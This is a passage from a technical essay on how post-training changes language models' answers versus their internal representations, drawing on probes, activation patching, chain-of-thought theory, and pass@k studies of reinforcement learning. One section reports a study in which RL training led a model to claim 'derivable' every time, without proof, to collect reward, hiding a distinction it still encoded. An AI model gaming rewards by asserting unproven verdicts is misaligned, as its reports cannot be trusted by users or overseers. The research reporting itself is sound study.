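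Layers from the two 32-layer checkpoints can be combined because both come from the same weights and still encode information in compatible ways. The hybrids wrote fluent text. If supervised fine-tuning changed only the last steps before the answer, the upper layers should determine the result, but on the textbook summaries the lower layers did.

| Model or hybrid | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
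| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
| Lower layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |

The change in the answers therefore depends on weights far below the vocabulary layer, the layer where the Baichuan team had looked for it. The Apertus results need some caution because the hybrids' scores fell both above and below the range of their parents' scores. Hybrids stayed close to their parents on a control task about factual statements, but the models were good at that task, and judgments near chance are easier to disturb. On the chats, putting early base layers into the SFT model removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but putting early SFT layers into the base model did not produce it.

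### Activation patching

Stitching exchanges the hidden states at every position. Activation patching exchanges only some of them, which can show where in the prompt the change sits:

1. Run the prompt through one checkpoint, the donor, and save its hidden states at one layer.
2. Run the same prompt through the other checkpoint, the recipient.
3. At that layer, replace the recipient's hidden states at selected positions, such as the text or the question, with the donor's.
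4. Let the recipient finish, and measure how far its d′ moves toward the donor's.

Exchanging the base and SFT models' layer-16 states at the text had almost no effect. The Apertus base model stayed at 0.43 with the SFT model's text states. Exchanging the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the models. The SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the base model's states there, and the base model fell to −0.42 with the SFT model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

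The text states had no effect at any layer in OLMo 2, but in Apertus they accounted for between about a fifth and two thirds of the difference at various layers up to layer 12, so SFT had changed something in how Apertus encoded the text itself. A patch at layer 16 can't show where a change began, because the question positions have already collected information from the text in the layers below.

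The probe results were similar. When Laubrock fitted a probe on the base model and applied it to the post-trained model, or the reverse, it performed almost as well at the text positions, although many of these probes were too close to perfect for the test to reveal much. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, transferring a probe lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. In four of the six families, even a probe refitted after post-training did worse there on at least one corpus. A lower d′ for refitted probes is a fall in capability by the Baichuan study's measure.

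Other recent comparisons also point to the positions between the user's text and the answer. Laubrock cites Minder and others, who found that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the special tokens that mark speakers' turns. When Loos and Eberle swapped stored states between base and fine-tuned models, the fine-tuned behaviour transferred mainly through those tokens and the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). Gupta and others found that post-training retunes mechanisms from pretraining that route cues to the answer.

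In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured whether single components, such as attention heads, pushed a model toward a preferred response or away from it. They often found both effects on the same prompt. DPO rearranged these effects substantially and could weaken the opposing components, but they sometimes remained.

### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the main analyses on public sets of true and false statements because the authorship texts can't be shared. On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training had the opposite effect. Refitted probes reached a d′ of 4.54, the highest the test could register, in every base model.

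| Model | Base answers | SFT answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

(The two Gemma base models gave the words "True" and "False" little probability, so their first figures are less reliable.)

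OLMo 2 and Apertus show the same pattern as the Baichuan study, here measured from the base model onward. This is better evidence than the authorship results that the base model encoded something worth expressing, since counting words can't establish whether Bokaro is in China. Post-training changed the answers much less on affirmative statements about diverse facts, where the base models' answers were already close to what a probe could read. That fits the idea that post-training helps most when a model's answers don't reflect what it encodes.

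However, the repair wasn't only in the read-out. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a truth probe fitted on simple affirmative statements sorted negated ones the wrong way round, with d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. It seems to have detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, a probe fitted the same way on the new checkpoint sorted them correctly, with d′ of 0.69 and 3.05. So although Du and colleagues found the truth direction stable for simple facts, its relation to more complex ones can change.

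Stitching located most of the repair in layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could use these states correctly, so they had lacked a better encoding of the statement. When the statement came before the question, the transfer was still 75%, so the new encoding didn't depend on information about the task. In Apertus, the statement states transferred at most 23%, while the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. The two models had nearly the same symptom but different repairs, and only the repair in Apertus fits the description "same representation, new read-out" fairly well.

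### Changing the answers with 2,000 labels

Post-training may have helped with negation and worsened judgments of authorship because of what the fine-tuning data contained. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false in OLMo 2's SFT data, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgments. The labels on the added authorship judgments were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal texts come from AI. Another version was trained on an unrelated judgment about topics. The table gives the d′ of the answers about authorship.

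| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

The labelled texts were all news articles. Models fine-tuned on correct labels sorted other news almost perfectly, and also did better on newspaper segments and textbook summaries from different AI systems. On the chats, their answers were worse than chance. Probes fitted in the fine-tuned models did about as well as probes fitted in the base model, so the training mostly changed how the models used the available information in their answers.

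Fine-tuning appears to have connected the answer to features the base model already had, including where those features gave the wrong result. Another possibility is that the model may have learned a new skill that depends little on pretraining, since 2,000 labels are enough to train a simple word classifier from scratch. Laubrock tested this on the chats. The answers of the models trained on correct labels correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted on the base model, but at only 0.32 with a classifier that counted words and 0.43 with one that counted short strings of letters. The correlation with the probe stayed near 0.6 after controlling for either classifier.

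The experiment doesn't explain the original decline. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations alone left the answers close to the base model's, while the official SFT, which used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, lowered OLMo 2 to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and summaries. The difference could be due to the amount of data, its content or the training method.

### When reinforcement learning leaves only one answer

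SFT accounts for most of these changes, but RLVR can also make a model's answers diverge from a probe's readings. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a goal follows. The model received a fixed reward for claiming "derivable" without a proof. It was rewarded for "underivable" only if it also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. When the unproved claim had the higher average reward, the model often learned to make it every time. In ten runs on the easier puzzles, it ended up giving the right verdict on at most 1% of the underivable ones.

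Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe at the last token of the prompt, and it was 99% accurate. They then applied it to the collapsed models without refitting it. Its AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so derivable puzzles nearly always scored higher than underivable ones. But with its original cut-off it classified only 51 to 73% of the puzzles correctly, because the scores of underivable puzzles had moved past the cut-off to the "derivable" side. Refitted probes classified at least 97.5% of the puzzles correctly.

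So the model hadn't lost the distinction when it stopped reporting it. The result is weak evidence about pretraining, since the starting model was instruction-tuned and the researchers had already fine-tuned it again on puzzles of this kind. It also doesn't fit the simplest account of expression, in which only the read-out changes, because the hidden states themselves moved in these runs. An unchanged read-out, using the old cut-off, would give the new wrong answer on most underivable puzzles. At the probe's layer, much of the collapse is therefore a change in representation that preserves the information, and a score based only on ranking, like the Baichuan probe's, would barely change.

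## Whether the probe reading is a ceiling on the model's answers

The third premise of the Baichuan argument is that the accuracy of written answers approaches but doesn't exceed the probe's accuracy. Yan and colleagues tested this mostly on questions of fact and everyday reasoning, which a model can often answer at once. The premise is much less accurate for puzzles and mathematics, where models now usually write out their reasoning before answering.

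### One pass or many

A probe at the end of a prompt reads the result of one pass through the network, so it can only detect what the network computes within a fixed number of layers. A model that writes a chain of thought makes a new pass for every token, and each pass takes in everything written so far. If the model writes that Alice now has the red ball, later passes can use that fact from their first layers onward.

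*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on puzzles of this kind, in which five objects change hands several times. The model got 19% right when told to answer directly, about the same as guessing, and 84% when told to reason step by step.

There are theoretical reasons to expect such gaps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes simple problems that a standard transformer can't solve if it has to answer immediately, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) attributes the limit to the network's depth, which bounds how many computations can happen one after another in a single pass. Writing out T steps raises that number to T. A recent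 overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Under standard conjectures, written steps can take a transformer beyond TC⁰. With no limit on the number of steps, it can simulate any computer program.

A linear probe adds only one weighted sum, so the network and probe together face the same limit as the network alone. For problems outside TC⁰, a probe of the prompt therefore can't be a ceiling on what a model could write. But the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit while the network stays the same size, so they don't show whether a particular model solves a particular short puzzle in one pass.

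### Probe readings before any reasoning

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven public versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Two are pretrained models, the base model and a "Math" version with further pretraining on mathematical text, and two more are instruction-tuned versions of these. The other three are reasoning models. R1Distill and OpenR1 were trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and SimpleRL was trained with reinforcement learning. The paper repeats the main experiments on four versions of Llama-3.1-8B and six of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

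They used four tasks. ZebraPuzzle involves working out who lives where from clues about the residents of several houses. MuseD requires chains of 3 to 25 deductions from statements such as "All S are Q". MATH contains competition problems, here presented with candidate answers to judge. HaluEval contains factual questions and serves as a control that needs little reasoning. Each task has true–false and multiple-choice versions, and the first two also have three difficulty levels, which makes 16 tests.

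The probe is a linear classifier on the final layer's hidden state at the last token. Zhang and colleagues also trained the input vectors of a few special tokens used to pose the question, plus a small adjustment to the network's other input vectors, and froze everything else. They fitted the probe separately for each model on thousands of labelled examples, so it is far more flexible than Baichuan's PCA probe. It also changes the network's input, so it can influence the computation as well as read the result.

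They call the probe's accuracy "initial representation quality" when the network has seen only the problem, and "final representation quality" when it has also seen a chain of thought. The table gives initial accuracy, in percent, for some of the tests. The last two columns show the largest gain over the base model, in percentage points, by any of the other six versions.

| Test | Guessing | Probe, random network | Probe, base model | Largest probe gain | Largest written gain |
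|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, true–false, hard | 50.00 | 52.20 | 60.25 | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| Zebra, multiple choice, hard | 22.22 | 25.00 | 37.00 | 2.95 | 12.75 |
| MuseD, multiple choice, easy | 25.00 | 57.24 | 100.00 | 0 | 14.24 |
| MuseD, multiple choice, hard | 25.00 | 35.28 | 89.08 | 3.44 | 15.92 |
| MATH, true–false | 50.00 | 53.70 | 64.90 | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, choice of two | 50.00 | 51.45 | 60.95 | 12.05 | 54.25 |
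| HaluEval, true–false | 50.00 | 52.31 | 60.02 | 2.42 | 10.81 |

On most tests, a probe of a randomly initialized network does little better than guessing, so the base model's higher scores must depend on what it learned in pretraining. The exception is the multiple-choice version of MuseD, where a probe of a random network scores 35 to 57% and guessing would score 25%. A shortcut could explain this. At the easy and medium levels, the conclusion depends on every premise. By the usual rules of syllogisms, a negative premise then makes the conclusion negative, and a premise about "some" makes the conclusion about "some" too. Spotting words like "not" and "exists" would therefore narrow down the answer without any chain of deductions. The hard level adds irrelevant premises, so the shortcut no longer works, and the random network does much worse there. The base model's perfect scores at the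 easier levels are therefore weak evidence that it makes long deductions in a single pass.

(The paper also derives an upper limit on the accuracy a probe could reach without help from the network. With 20,000 examples, this limit drops below 100% only if the probe's trainable weights hold less than about 14,400 bits. The probe has far more weights than that, so the comparison with a random network is better evidence.)

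The probe results before reasoning look similar to Baichuan's. The largest probe gain is under 5 points on 13 of the 16 tests, while written accuracy rises by 11 to 54 points. Four of those 13 tests couldn't have shown a probe gain because the base model already scored 100%. Some of the written gain may also come from formatting, since a program had to find each answer inside a box.

MATH is the main exception, with probe gains of 11 to 12 points, but post-training may not explain all of that increase. All three reasoning models descend from the Math version, so comparing them with the base model also measures the effect of that version's extra pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B allows a cleaner comparison because its post-trained versions come directly from the base model. Its probe gains were at most 4.15 points on the true–false version of MATH, while written accuracy rose by up to 57.40 points.

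### Where the ceiling fails

On the harder Zebra and MATH tests, the strongest reasoning models wrote the correct answer more often than the initial probe identified it. This contradicts the third premise more directly than the question-by-question exceptions in the Baichuan data, because the models' overall scores are higher than the probe's. But initial probe accuracy was higher than written accuracy on 10 of the 16 tests, which is consistent with the premise.

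Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the initial reading predicts which questions a model will get right. They used the AUC to check whether the probe gave the right answer a higher probability on questions the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong. For the instruction-tuned model and R1Distill, the AUC on the hard true–false tests was between 0.51 and 0.59, not far above chance. They report that the AUC is consistently below 0.6, but their appendix lists 0.60 and 0.61 for multiple-choice Zebra. For a probe fitted after the chain of thought, the AUC on the reasoning tests was 0.62 to 0.95.

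They conclude that the model builds its answer while writing rather than just putting an initial judgment into words. That is plausible for the puzzles, but the low AUC is weaker evidence than it seems, because the initial AUC was just as low on HaluEval (0.56 and 0.50), which needs little reasoning. The probe may be measuring something other than the judgment the model acts on.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted small nonlinear probes at every position of a chain of thought to see when the answer becomes readable. One task was parity, or determining whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In a model that they had trained on such tasks with reinforcement learning, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 when the model had one digit left to count, and 0.97 once it had counted them all. Anyone who treated the initial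 reading as a ceiling would have predicted that this model could do no better than chance.

The result was different for knowledge questions. On CommonsenseQA, which the Baichuan study also used, probe accuracy rose within the first few tokens. This helps explain why the ceiling looked convincing in that study, which used tasks that a model can largely solve in a single pass. Even so, on almost all of the 12 tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, the early probe was less accurate than the same model answering directly, without a chain of thought. The prompts weren't identical, because the probe read states from the model's thinking mode, but a probe that is less accurate than the model's immediate answers is a poor upper bound.

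### Probe readings after the reasoning

Perhaps the ceiling should be measured from the hidden states after the chain of thought. When Zhang and colleagues added growing portions of each response to the input, probe accuracy rose on Zebra and MATH, most of all for the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It stayed nearly level on HaluEval and tended to fall on MuseD, where it had started close to perfect. The models' written answers were generally still less accurate than the probe's final reading, even though the probe was given at most 5,120 tokens of a response and the models had a window of 32,768.

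This defends the third premise by giving up the second. The initial reading stays roughly level through post-training, but it isn't a ceiling on hard tasks. Post-training raises the final reading, which is closer to a ceiling. The Baichuan argument needs one measure that stays roughly level through post-training and is also a ceiling on the model's answers.

The final reading is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than a reading taken before the model writes anything, because the reasoning may already state the answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of true–false puzzles and doesn't finish the rest. A probe that copied the stated answers and guessed on the unfinished puzzles would score about 90%. Its 10-point lead over the model would come from lucky guesses, not from anything the model knew but failed to write.

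Better evidence comes from moving hidden states between runs. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took the hidden state at one token of a chain of thought and inserted it at the end of a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this often produced the right answer, sometimes even when the chain itself had ended in a wrong one.

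Mehrafarin and Konstas extended this to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the hidden states that had produced the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama-3.1-8B's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for the chain of thought.

That doesn't mean the model could have reached 85% unaided. The experimenters used the correct answer to sort the states, and on a yes-or-no question some of the many states will usually give the right answer by luck. Baichuan's test with eight samples has the same weakness. Luck is much less likely to explain the result on multi-step arithmetic, where Llama answered 0.4% of problems correctly without a chain and 66% with one, and the rotation did better than either. But the useful information came from a chain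 the model had already written. Using a direction averaged over all the questions in a task left mean accuracy at 46%, and trying to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone didn't help either.

### Swapping the reasoning text

A chain of thought could improve the hidden states through its content or just by giving the network more passes. The trained weights could matter more than the text. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction-tuned model fixed and changed the text between the problem and the probe. They used reasoning by the base model, the instruction-tuned model and R1Distill. As controls, they used up to five repeats of the question, a row of dots, and reasoning about an unrelated problem. The dots and the unrelated reasoning were each as long as the instruction-tuned model's own chain.

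None of the controls improved probe accuracy. When the instruction-tuned model processed another model's reasoning, its readings looked more like the other model's than its own usual ones. In a further test, reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 improved the base model's readings too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the text drives the change in the hidden states, and that differences between the models' weights contribute little.

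The result for dots may not hold for larger models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve*, had models answer competition problems immediately, with or without filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem did the same, though many weaker models showed no significant gain. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) explains that filler tokens give a transformer extra parallel computation but, unlike written steps, can't let it solve problems outside TC⁰. Reasoning still helped Opus 4.5 far more than filler did, raising its score on the same problems to 90.6%.

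A bigger problem for the swap experiments is that the borrowed text may hand over the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition, when the weaker model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first successes came only when the text had already stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before that point. (Both figures cover only problems that the stronger model had solved.)

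As in the first condition, Zhang and colleagues' probe reads the state without letting the model continue. The base model's improvement with DeepSeek-R1's text could therefore show little more than an ability to read a solution. To rule this out, they would have to cut each chain before the answer appears.

The second condition suggests that partial reasoning helps. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning can be enough for weaker models to solve problems they had failed. Such a model can evidently work out much of a solution once it has the right start.

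### Two readings of the result

One interpretation is that the base model already had the capacity, and post-training taught it to write text that uses it. This fits the nearly level initial readings and the effect of borrowed reasoning on the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) offer more direct support in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They let a base model write the solution and compared each next token with a reasoning model's choice. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the reasoning model's hidden states to pick one of 5 to 15 behaviours, such as checking a result, and added a vector for that behaviour to the base model's hidden states.

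These hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between four reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and their base models on three mathematics tests. For the largest model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 69.5% for the base model to 95.5% for the hybrid, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. The vectors acted on only 5 to 12% of tokens, and random vectors made the answers worse.

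The hybrids recovered only 11% for four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation teaches new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use existing ones, though they acknowledge that their vectors may have worked less well on the imitation-trained models. The two strongest models in Zhang and colleagues' study were also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. So the case that the capacity existed before fine-tuning is weakest for the models whose final readings rose the most.

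On the other reading, post-training adds the capability to produce the text. Producing good reasoning is harder than following it, as with proofs. Even the successful hybrids needed a trained reasoning model at every token to determine when to intervene, and that information made the difference between 69.5% and 95.5%. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a smaller case, in which a model learned after pretraining to use something it already represented. A direction computed from a base model's hidden states made the reasoning model backtrack, but had no such effect in the base model.

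Zhang and colleagues' wording supports both readings. They write that models have already acquired reasoning ability in pretraining, but they also call reaching a better final state "a capability acquired during post-training". The two statements are compatible if the first is about what a model can do in one pass or with someone else's reasoning, and the second is about what it can do with reasoning it writes itself. By the second standard, how much the base model lacked depends on how often it writes a successful chain of reasoning without help, which neither a probe nor a test that supplies someone else's reasoning can measure.

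## Capability as what a model can reach in many attempts

The most direct way to measure how often a base model writes a successful chain of reasoning is to sample many chains and count the successes. This suggests a second meaning of capability, the set of problems a model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. Measuring it requires no probe, and poor formatting matters less, because a base model that rambles through 95 attempts still gets credit if the 96th is right. Researchers have mostly used this measure to study RLVR, the kind of post-training that the Baichuan study left out.

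### Counting successes

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. The experimenter draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for instance, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 78%. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, would give 67%, and on average it underestimates the true value. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over the problems.

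A model can score higher than another at k = 1 but lower at large k. Suppose a base model answers each of two problems 100 times, getting problem A right 20 times and problem B right 5 times. After reinforcement learning, the model gets A right 80 times out of 100 and never gets B right.

| k | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
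| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 80.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 23.0% | 45.6% | 100.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 41.6% | 66.1% | 100.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

The trained model is more than three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when both get ten attempts. If capability means what a model can solve in many attempts, training made this model more reliable but less capable.

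### The case that reinforcement learning sharpens the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by RLVR, drawing 128 to 1,024 answers per problem. Both versions got the same prompt, without solved examples. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

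They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on one attempt nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 5 points. This run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, so three of them matched or slightly beat the base model. The drop in pass@256 therefore seems to depend on how long training continues, and it is less general than the paper's summary suggests.

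The lists of solved problems point the same way. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, of which its starting model had missed one. (That starting model was already instruction-tuned, as were the others in the coding and image experiments.)

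Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, meaning that it gives their tokens high probability on average. They tested this on only two problems, and because perplexity averages over every token, a few improbable but decisive steps may barely change it. Compared with ten certain tokens, ten tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 7%, but would make the whole solution 10³⁰ times less likely.

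The counts of solved problems don't have this weakness, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds a similar count. It examines 29 school arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its likeliest token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt, so they were well within its reach over many attempts. The paper also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning beyond eliciting what the base model could already do.

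These results are the best behavioural evidence for something like the Baichuan conclusion, but they cover only reinforcement learning. When Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. So by this measure post-training can add capability, at least when a stronger teacher supplies the solutions.

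### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening it directly should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling whole solutions with probability proportional to p⁴, where p is the base model's probability for the solution.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model opens with step A 40% of the time and always continues the same way, and opens with step B 60% of the time and splits evenly between two continuations. The three solutions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives the A solution 61%. Applying the same power only to the choice of opening gives A 16%, because 0.6⁴ is about five times 0.4⁴. Sharpening whole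 solutions therefore favours openings that lead to one very likely solution over openings that lead to several less likely ones.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes a draft in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version depending mainly on its probability under the base model. No step uses the correct answer. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

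On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but low temperature alone achieved 67%. Much of the apparent gain arose because ordinary sampling from the base model was too random, which may also have been true of Baichuan's written answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO by 57.3% to 53.7%, though the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics.

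Harder problems gave a different result. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently improve results on the AIME problems they tried, and it nearly doubled the share of responses that never reached a final answer, from 12% to 22%. Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain from training across three models. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a base model already sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

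They then built a hybrid that runs both models on the same text. Where the models' most likely next tokens differ, it uses the trained model's, and everywhere else it samples from the base model. About 4% of the tokens come from the trained model, yet the hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

One of those tokens is the first in the response, where the trained model usually writes "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%. Later replacements added another 5.2 points but were harder to imitate. Using the base model's own most probable token at the same positions gave 14.7%, and a rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

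Every borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's, so the 4% figure does not mean that training changed only 4% of what matters. Like the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues, this one relied on a trained model's guidance. Pass@k measures how the base model does without that guidance.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
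|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model needed 256 attempts to catch up with the trained model, which supports Yue and colleagues. But the hybrid beat the trained model by 6.1 points at 256 attempts (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0), so the trained model's score over many attempts understates the value of its choices. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain because the interval just includes zero, and the hybrid had the advantage of using two models at every step.

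### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k gives full credit for a correct final answer, however the model got there. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Language models can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

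In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, for K up to 1,024, using another language model to judge each chain three times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found valid solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions unlike the training data.

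Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning. They excluded AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without reasoning, then checked the hardest remaining problems it had solved. At least one chain of reasoning was valid in five of the six clear cases, compared with four of six for the trained model. On school arithmetic, the counts were 24 of 25 for Qwen2.5-7B and 23 of 25 for the trained model. The samples are small and the models differ from the one Wen and colleagues tested, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

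The AIME 2025 comparison is the most persuasive part of the reply because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. Its weak point is the judge, which is instructed to count missing steps as an error, so a base model that reasons correctly but writes too little down could lose credit. Some of the gap might therefore be a difference in expression, which the measure was meant to exclude.

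Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to make correct chains more frequent, provided that correct chains lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do. The proof doesn't show that training creates correct chains where the model had none.

### Longer training and worked solutions

*ProRL* (Liu and others, 2025) suggests that earlier experiments trained for too few steps to allow real exploration and used only one domain, such as mathematics. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts and a persistent lead on programming problems, where guessing rarely works. In contrast, Yue and colleagues found that reach kept shrinking as they trained for longer, though they trained only up to 450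 steps and only on mathematics.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify a reason why more of the same training may not help. GRPO draws a group of attempts at a problem and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero and so is every advantage, and the problem teaches the model nothing. With eight attempts and a success rate of one in a thousand, that happens more than 99% of the time.

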